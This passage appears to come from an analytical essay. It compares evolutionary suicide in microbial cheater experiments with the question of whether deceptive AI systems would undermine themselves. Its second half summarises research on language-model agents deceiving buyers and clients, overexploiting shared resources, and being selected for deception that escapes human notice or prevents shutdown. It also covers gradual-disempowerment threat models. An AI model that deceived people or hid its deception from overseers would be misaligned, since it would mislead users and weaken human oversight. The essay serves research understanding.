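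The proof leaves out chance and makes two assumptions that can fail: that a mutant's growth rate has a definite value even when the population size is zero, and that the point of extinction can be understood from nearby population sizes alone. Models of this kind also usually assume, not always correctly, that evolution proceeds by small, rare mutations, with the population settling down between them.

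*Evolutionary suicide through a non-catastrophic bifurcation* (Boldin and Kisdi, 2016) shows how, in models, a pathogen's evolution can drive its hosts to extinction. The models assume that a host meets the same number of others however few remain, a reasonable approximation for sexually transmitted infections or for animals in herds. A pathogen's success then depends on the share of hosts that are healthy, not on their number. A shrinking population therefore does not weaken selection for a harmful strain, and the hosts can decline smoothly to zero. This can happen even as the pathogen becomes less deadly, because infected hosts live longer and infect more of the others. Microbes that stay clumped together as their numbers fall might face a similar danger, since a cheater would still have neighbours to exploit.

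The assumption about nearby population sizes fails when a population goes through large cycles. *Self-extinction through optimizing selection* (Parvinen and Dieckmann, 2013) gives an example in which consumers evolve to harvest a shared resource more and more intensively, and both populations begin to swing between high and low numbers. Raising the harvesting intensity by only 0.3%, from 0.2234 to 0.2240, turns these lasting cycles into certain extinction. The swings change before extinction, although average numbers may give little warning.

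The assumption that evolution proceeds in small, slow steps mostly doesn't hold in the experiments with microbes. A cheater that has lost a whole gene is a large step, and it can spread as fast as the population's size changes. In *Myxococcus*, this can carry cheaters past the share at which selection stops favoring them. The *csgA* mutants stop gaining share somewhere between 50% and 67%, but a single round of starvation can take them from 50% to about 80%, where no spores form.

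### Comparing the experiments

The table compares the main experiments under the conditions researchers used. The final column gives the result for the whole population, not only for the group or structure.

| System | Shared good | Essential? | How much the producer keeps | Critical density? | Mixing | Cheaters' share when decline began | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Myxococcus* | Signal for building fruiting bodies | During starvation | Unknown | Too few signalling cells stop development | Mixed in broth every cycle | 50–67% for a fall in *csgA* mixtures' spores | Four outcomes, including extinction |
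| *P. aeruginosa* in a chemostat | Protease and the food it releases | Yes | Nothing extra, in the model | Yes, in a simpler model | Constant stirring | Unknown (10% about two days earlier) | 3 of 4 cultures fell below detection |
| *P. aeruginosa* on casein alone | Protease and the food it releases | Yes | Not measured | Not measured | Daily transfer | Above 60% | 4 of 5 populations given cheaters collapsed |
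| *P. aeruginosa* on casein with ammonium sulfate | Protease and the food it releases | Yes, but not for nitrogen | Not measured | Not measured | Daily transfer | No decline, with cheaters at 20–27% | Coexistence |
| Yeast on sucrose | Sugar released by invertase | For surviving heavy dilution | About 1% | Yes, measured | Daily transfer | No decline at 91% without a shock | Coexistence, but collapse after a severe shock |
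| *P. fluorescens* | Floating mat | For the mat, not the cells | Neighbouring daughter cells get much of the benefit | Not measured | Unshaken | 24% on day three, before mats failed | Mats sank, population survived |
| Slime mould | Stalk | Less so when researchers move the spores | Nothing for cells that die in the stalk | Not measured | Spores mixed every round | No collapse at up to 69% non-fruiting clones | All lines survived |
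| *Neurospora* | Fungal body | No, cheaters make some spores alone | Unknown | None found | Spores spread evenly, colonies fuse | No collapse at 100% | Fewer spores, all lines survived |

Whether a population collapses or cheaters and cooperators coexist depends more on how much the remaining cooperators can supply and how quickly the population is losing cells than on the share of cheaters, which does not predict the outcome.

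In every case where a whole population died or headed towards extinction, it needed a particular good to survive. Yeast under heavy dilution also depended on such a good, but survived the spread of cheaters. Yeast cooperators regain the advantage when sugar becomes scarce, whereas in the *P. aeruginosa* chemostat model the cheaters always keep theirs.

### Which conditions did researchers actually change?

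The strongest evidence comes from experiments that changed a single condition in one organism, such as the supply of protease or ammonium sulfate in *P. aeruginosa* or dilution in yeast.

Dai and colleagues found a critical density in yeast only at the harsher dilutions. Whether an organism appears to have one may therefore depend as much on how harshly the experimenter dilutes the culture as on the species.

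The amount of the good that producers keep varies mostly between systems. Yeast keeps some of its sugar and coexists with cheaters, but it also differs from *P. aeruginosa* in its food, how it controls production and how researchers transferred it. Any of these could contribute to the different outcomes. A better test would use strains of one species that differ only in how much of the good they keep. Raj and Saini's evolved yeast comes close, but they did not measure how much sugar it keeps.

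Researchers varied how easily cheaters could reach cooperators in slime moulds and *Neurospora*, and the results show that keeping the two apart can restrain cheaters. But those populations had so many spores to spare that the experiments could not show whether separation would save a population close to extinction.

Models suggest that movement could cause a cooperating population to collapse. Dieckmann and Ferrière describe one by Le Galliard and colleagues (2003) in which individuals that move around a lot can survive only if they help one another substantially. But movement also brings helpers into contact with mutants that help slightly less. These mutants spread, followed by others that help even less, until there is too little help to sustain the population.

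### How far do the laboratory results reach?

Researchers often created or chose the cheaters and added them in large numbers, whereas a new mutant in nature starts as a single cell. But in some experiments with *P. aeruginosa*, slime moulds and *Neurospora*, cheaters arose by mutation.

The small number of replicates is a more serious limit. All four mixed chemostat cultures declined and both cultures of cooperators held steady, but if cheaters made no difference, this split would still occur by chance once in 15 experiments. The evidence is stronger than that probability alone, because Lynn and colleagues tracked density over several days and a mathematical model predicts the same decline. Even so, six cultures are too few to establish how often such a population collapses.

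The researchers also chose a pump speed that cooperators could just withstand. A much faster pump would probably have washed out the cooperators even without cheaters, and with the pump off neither type would have disappeared. The chosen speed was sensible for testing whether cheaters can cause a collapse, but the experiment provides little evidence of how often natural conditions fall within that range.

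Natural populations also have barriers that well-mixed flasks lack. Khan (2024) argues in *The Limits of Our Explanation* that simple models of cooperation often leave out the environment and genetic differences that affect it. *Myxococcus* cells, for example, exchange outer-membrane material only with cells that carry a matching surface protein called TraA. The exchange can repair damaged cells, but it can also poison cells with matching TraA that are not close relatives. This could make it harder for a cheater to move into other strains. It would not necessarily protect the cheater's own strain, because a mutant that has just stopped signalling would normally still carry its parent's TraA.

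### Is collapse rare, or just hard to see?

Lynn and colleagues say that very few experiments have directly shown a population collapsing, and they name only two earlier examples, *Myxococcus* and the *P. fluorescens* mats. The second does not meet their own definition of a collapsing tragedy, since the bacteria survived when the mats sank. They also leave out the *P. aeruginosa* populations that collapsed under daily transfer. Those populations stopped growing, but researchers did not show that every cell had died. The number of direct demonstrations depends partly on whether collapse means a severe crash or the death of every cell.

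Collapses are rarely recorded partly because undiluted cultures cannot show an extinction. Lynn and colleagues add that some researchers have relied on relative fitness even when their methods would have let them watch for a collapse. The small number of recorded collapses is therefore poor evidence that collapse is unusual, even in the laboratory.

It is even weaker evidence about nature, where a population that destroys itself is no longer there to study. Parvinen and Dieckmann note that an enormous number of species in the fossil record have died out, but that it is hard to tell whether evolutionary suicide was the cause. Even the Irish elk, a well-known candidate, is a doubtful case. Rankin, López-Sepulcre and colleagues suggest in *Species-level selection reduces selfishness through competitive exclusion* that its massive antlers, an example of wasteful competition within a species,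 may have contributed to its extinction, but they call this far from certain.

Parvinen and Dieckmann offer two answers to why life persists if selection can be so destructive. Evolutionary suicide may be common, or other forces may usually prevent it. For example, a trait may become too harmful to the individual before it endangers the population, or relatives may live close together and benefit from one another's restraint. Both answers could be right, since evolutionary suicide could be common in populations without such protection.

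A harm that would be only a component tragedy in an isolated flask can also be fatal when the species has a competitor. Rankin and colleagues modelled two species that share some of their food. One of the species wastes resources on internal conflict. On its own, it would settle at a level of selfishness that wastes about 9% of its resources, and its population would be only slightly smaller than without the conflict. In the model, when its competitor has no such conflict, it goes extinct before reaching that level.

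They then simulated communities in which many species evolved, split and died out. Among the surviving species, the median incentive to be selfish fell to about half its starting value when species evolved in isolation, and to about a quarter when they also competed with one another. If real communities work this way, the species alive today are a biased sample, because the ones most prone to ruinous conflict have already gone extinct. An observer of one of those extinctions might also have blamed the competitor that took over, not the conflict within the species that had weakened it.

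## Would dominance by deceptive AI systems limit itself?

In the chemostat, cheaters spread until the culture could no longer feed itself, and then they washed out along with the cooperators. Deceptive AI systems might seem likely to fail in the same way. If enough of them misled people, people would stop believing AI systems, and deception would stop working. Deception here means inducing false beliefs in order to benefit from them, as in the survey *AI Deception* (2025).

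The argument needs five premises:

1. Deceptive systems outcompete honest ones.
2. They depend on something that only honest conduct maintains, such as trust or reliable information.
3. They cannot replace it with anything else.
4. It fails once deception is common.
5. The failure removes the deceivers while something recoverable remains.

A brief search found no published arguments for or against this idea, so the rest of this section tests it as an analogy. The argument fails if any one of its premises fails. The evidence is mixed on whether deception outcompetes honesty and whether it destroys trust, and there is almost no evidence that a collapse would remove the deceivers.

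### Does deception win?

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) was an early statement of the view that selection will favour selfish AI systems. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws on that paper, counts a trait as selfish if it expands AI systems' influence at the expense of humans. Deception can spread through selection because people are less likely to turn off a system that deceives them.

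In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested whether competition for an audience makes language models less truthful. They used two small open models, Qwen and Llama, to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote two messages, twenty simulated readers chose between them, and training reinforced the winner. The table gives results for the training method that also taught the models to predict the readers' comments.

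| Model and task | Contests won against the untrained model | Deceptive messages before training | Deceptive messages after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, sales | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Qwen, elections | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Qwen, social media | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Llama, sales | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Llama, elections | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Llama, social media | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

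Deception rose in five of the six cases, although the models were instructed to stay truthful. The largest relative increase was 189%, for Qwen's posts, from about one post in 60 to one in 21. When El and Zou repeated the work with readers defined by age, income and similar facts instead of biographies, disinformation in campaign statements did not rise on average. The gains in popularity were real, at least for sales, where people preferred the trained Llama's product description in 520 of 925 comparisons. But the trained models may have won through better style, with some extra falsehoods as a side effect. Most of their messages contained no detected deception, so these models were far from the dominance the argument requires.

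The rates were much higher in *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026), in which language-model agents bid for simulated contracts in 50 scenarios. The client, also a language model, had access only to the bidders' claims, while an auditor had access to their actual abilities. After one session, each agent reviewed it and rewrote its own instructions. GPT-5, which had no explicit permission to deceive, increased its win rate from 6% to 48%, and the share of its turns containing a deception rose from 64% to 78%.

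Ying and colleagues call deception an "evolutionarily stable strategy", which normally means that no rare alternative can invade once everyone uses it. A single revision cannot establish that. They also found that agents steered towards honesty could do very well, and Gemini won every contract. By the auditor's count, however, Gemini and Kimi made over five false claims per session under this guidance, while agents without guidance made fewer than four. Gemini and Kimi were hardly honest, so their success is weak evidence about whether honesty can win.

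As described, neither experiment let customers refuse to deal again with a seller who had fooled them. *Agent Bazaar* (2026) included reputations, with buyers rating sellers after each purchase. Twelve language-model sellers offered used cars to twelve buyers over 50 time steps. One deceptive operator controlled some of the sellers and advertised poor cars as good ones. Even when this operator ran nine of the twelve sellers, they took only 10–17% of the revenue, so each honest seller earned roughly 15 to 27 times as much as each deceptive one. These figures are for revenue, not profit, and the researchers fixed the number of deceivers instead of letting successful sellers multiply. Still, deceptive sellers did poorly in this market, which is a problem for any argument that begins with deceivers taking over.

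### How a market can lose all its buyers

Economists have long known that dishonesty can destroy the trade it exploits. Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, considers a used-car market where sellers know the quality of their cars and buyers do not. All the cars therefore sell at the same price, and the owners of the best ones keep them.

In his example, quality is spread evenly between 0 and 2. Owners value a car at its quality and buyers value it at one and a half times as much, so every car should change hands. But at any price p up to 2, owners offer only cars with a quality below p, and the average quality on offer is p/2. To a buyer, the average car is worth

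1.5 × p/2 = 0.75p

which is less than the price. At a price of 1.60, for instance, the average car is worth 1.20 to buyers. If the price falls to 1.20, the owners of the better cars withdraw them, and the average car is worth only 0.90. No price is low enough, so nobody trades, even though every trade would have benefited both sides.

Akerlof applies the same reasoning to sellers who misrepresent their goods. They may harm society more by driving away honest business than by cheating buyers. His model therefore supports the idea that deception can destroy the trust it depends on.

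Akerlof's market gives little reason to expect a recovery, however. In the simulation with 144 sites, cooperation recovered where the last cheater happened to die before the last cooperator. In Akerlof's market, the owners of good cars leave first. If one came back after trade had stopped, buyers still could not recognise the good car. The owners of bad cars still exist and could return as soon as buyers did.

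Markets often avoid this outcome through guarantees, brand names and licences, which Akerlof calls counteracting institutions. A brand, for example, lets disappointed customers retaliate by not buying again. Such institutions protect honest sellers, but they can also preserve opportunities for the remaining deceivers by keeping buyers in the market. Honest and deceptive sellers would then probably coexist, as cooperators and cheaters did in the *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* cultures that had ammonium sulfate.

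### Fraud that customers put up with

In *Agent Bazaar*, trade shrank as deception spread, but the market did not close. Buyers made about ten bids per time step when three of the twelve sellers were deceptive and about six when nine were. Some of that fall may reflect the drop in honest sellers from nine to three.

*LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) found that some markets collapsed and others persisted when experts knew more than their customers about what the customers needed. When the agents met only once, the experts often set prices so high that customers could expect to lose from the deal, and many markets broke down. When the agents met repeatedly, the experts soon lowered their prices and customers came back. Fraud remained widespread, but the customers seemed to pay attention mostly to price. A market can therefore contain much deception and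 still keep its customers if they gain enough from trading or do not notice the deception.

People do not always notice deception. The survey *AI Deception* (2023) cites an experiment in which people followed a confident but untrustworthy chess-advising AI even when they also had advice from a trustworthy one. If such deception became common, people might keep trusting AI systems that were no longer honest. The wider system of people and AIs could also become fragile without visible signs, as the yeast populations did when cheaters spread but population size barely changed.

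### Could deceivers do without trust?

The argument that dominance by deceptive AI systems would limit itself treats them as obligate cheaters, which cannot survive without cooperators. A system that sells advice may depend on others in this way, because it needs customers who believe it, but a system that already controls money or machinery may not need anyone to believe it.

Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that incremental AI progress could erode human influence over the economy, government and other systems that society depends on, even without a hostile AI or a sudden breakthrough. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes one such path, in which AI displaces human workers until people cannot afford basic necessities. An economy that no longer needed people as workers or customers would lose little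 if they stopped trusting it. Similarly, the *P. aeruginosa* in cystic fibrosis patients survived the loss of shared siderophores, a public good, by getting iron from haem instead.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of these scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted technological progress. A collapse of trust could interrupt that progress, for instance by cutting off the revenue that pays for new systems. Such a collapse would harm AI systems if it came while they still needed human customers, but if it came after that, the loss would fall mainly on people.

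People can also get reliable information without depending on others to be honest. Inspectors can test a product, and courts can compel people to produce documents. Where claims are easy to check, deception may never destroy the good that, according to the argument, it depends on. Deceivers could survive there by avoiding the claims that people check.

### When language-model agents empty a lake

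No experiment described here follows deceptive AI systems through a collapse of trust and its aftermath, but several let AI agents exhaust a shared resource. The best known is in *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024). The paper introduces GovSim, a simulation for studying whether language models can manage such a resource.

In its fishing scenario, five agents running on the same model share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they privately choose how much to catch, then see one another's catches and discuss them. The remaining fish then double, up to the lake's limit. Each agent can take 10 tons a month indefinitely. If the stock falls below 5 tons, the resource collapses and nobody can catch anything again. Two other scenarios, about a pasture and a polluted river, use the same mathematics.

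Piatti and colleagues ran each model five times in each scenario, for up to 12 months. The best, GPT-4o, sustained the resource in 8 of its 15 runs, and most models never did. The weakest emptied the lake in the first month, so each agent got 20 tons instead of the 120 it would have got over the year with restraint. These models date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence about current systems.

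GovSim is also an imperfect model of cheating. The fish exist before the agents arrive, like Hardin's pasture, whereas trust exists only if somebody behaves honestly. The agents overfish rather than deceive one another, and they do not reproduce, so there is no selection.

The agents in these runs learned nothing from collapse because they had no resource left to manage differently. Later studies kept this feature. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) used newer models in groups of three or five agents, and its runs also stopped when the fish ran out. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) examines adaptation within GovSim, but adapting during a collapse is different from behaving better after one.

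Other researchers have changed the resource or the agents' motives. In *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026), four agents shared a renewable energy reserve. Each had surplus electricity by day and needed more at night. They were instructed to keep their own supply going but not to protect the reserve. The study describes the outcome as self-defeating overuse. Agents can therefore ruin a resource they need even when none of them intends to exploit the others.

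*The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025) compared altruistic, selfish and mixed groups of AI agents. Altruistic groups did best in harsh conditions, while mixed groups did better where resources were rich. Cheaters were likewise more dangerous to yeast populations under heavy dilution. AI groups running on smaller models tended to collapse early, whatever motives the researchers gave them.

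### Would selfish agents die out?

When agents copy whichever strategy earns more, a selfish strategy can persist as long as it earns more than the alternative, even if everyone earns very little. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) reports that populations of agents risk settling into outcomes that are poor for the group, and that the risk grows with population size.

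*Why Are We Moral?* (2025) reports the result closest to self-limitation. Language-model agents played members of a prehistoric hunter-gatherer society across 20 runs. Selfish agents fared badly, and the paper describes a "self-purging effect" among them. But they were not dominant to begin with, and the society they were part of was built on mutual help. Their failure under these conditions is not evidence that a world already dominated by deceivers would recover.

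In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) came closer to experimental evolution. They kept populations of 20 agents, all running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 but with different written instructions, and gave them arithmetic problems for 25 rounds. When an agent went bankrupt, a new agent replaced it, using an altered copy of a successful agent's instructions. The agents did not know the rules and received no feedback, so they could not scheme.

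In one market, every answer earned 100 units, wrong answers lost 500, and accuracy rose from 37% to 94%. In the other, wrong answers incurred no penalty, but agents paid one unit for each token, or fragment of text, they produced. Selection there favoured brevity, not wrong answers as such, but accuracy fell from 37% to 10% because agents that wrote less also reasoned less. Accuracy drifted upwards when there was no selection, so the way the instructions were altered does not alone explain the fall.

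This population could not collapse. The customer paid for every answer, even useless ones. At the end, agents in the second market produced an average of 160 tokens per problem, so they lost 60 units in a typical round. The population survived because each new agent arrived with 1,000 units, just as surviving *Pseudomonas fluorescens* lines replaced those that failed. A real business might also keep a failing kind of system going for some time if investors continued to fund it.

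### Who removes a deceptive model?

A bacterial cheater disappears when it can no longer grow. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) notes that AI reproduction will remain under human control, at least initially, because people decide which systems receive computing power. Maarten Boudry draws a similar distinction in the title of his 2026 article *Domesticated, not feral*, which Pilgrim and colleagues cite. People can therefore withdraw a deceptive model while it is still commercially successful, or keep using one that has damaged public trust.

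OpenAI reportedly shelved the planned release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, partly because of deception in internal tests. The developer stopped the model, much as an experimenter discards a culture. The model had not ruined a market or run out of people to deceive, which would be more like a culture washing out. Such intervention depends on someone detecting the deception, and if Hendrycks is right, selection will favour the systems whose deception people miss.

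A collapse also need not eliminate a model, because developers can store it indefinitely and run as many copies as they like when demand returns. An extinct bacterial strain, by contrast, cannot return unless someone has kept a sample.

AI agents can also change strategy without dying. A language model may need only a different instruction or a reason to behave differently, whereas a *lasR* mutant of *P. aeruginosa* needs a mutation before it can cooperate again. When Piatti and colleagues added a greedy newcomer to groups of GPT-4o agents, the number of successful runs fell from 8 to 5 out of 15. In one of the successful runs, the newcomer took a large share at first, then cut back after the other agents talked to it about this as fellow users of the resource. In the preliminary study *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (2025), defectors took over by the second round when the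 instructions specified no costs for punishment, but they lost out when being punished cost six times as much as punishing.

This flexibility could prevent a collapse, since deceptive systems might become honest as soon as lying no longer benefited them, but it would also let them start deceiving again later. *Disentangling trust from cooperation* (2025) models trust as a decision to monitor a partner less. For simplicity, it assumes that lost trust never returns, but it acknowledges that people can rebuild trust when their partners cooperate again. If people then check less carefully, deception becomes advantageous again. Trust and deception might rise and fall together for a long time without either disappearing.

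Even a collapse that removed every deceptive system could come too late. In the invented example of cheating bacteria, the population grew for seven cycles before it began to shrink. Deceptive AI systems could likewise do most of their damage while they were still commercially successful. When the population in a flask collapses, only its cells are harmed, but much of the harm from AI deception would fall on people who had never chosen to use the systems. If false claims swayed an election, for example, those people would still be bound by the result after the systems were gone.
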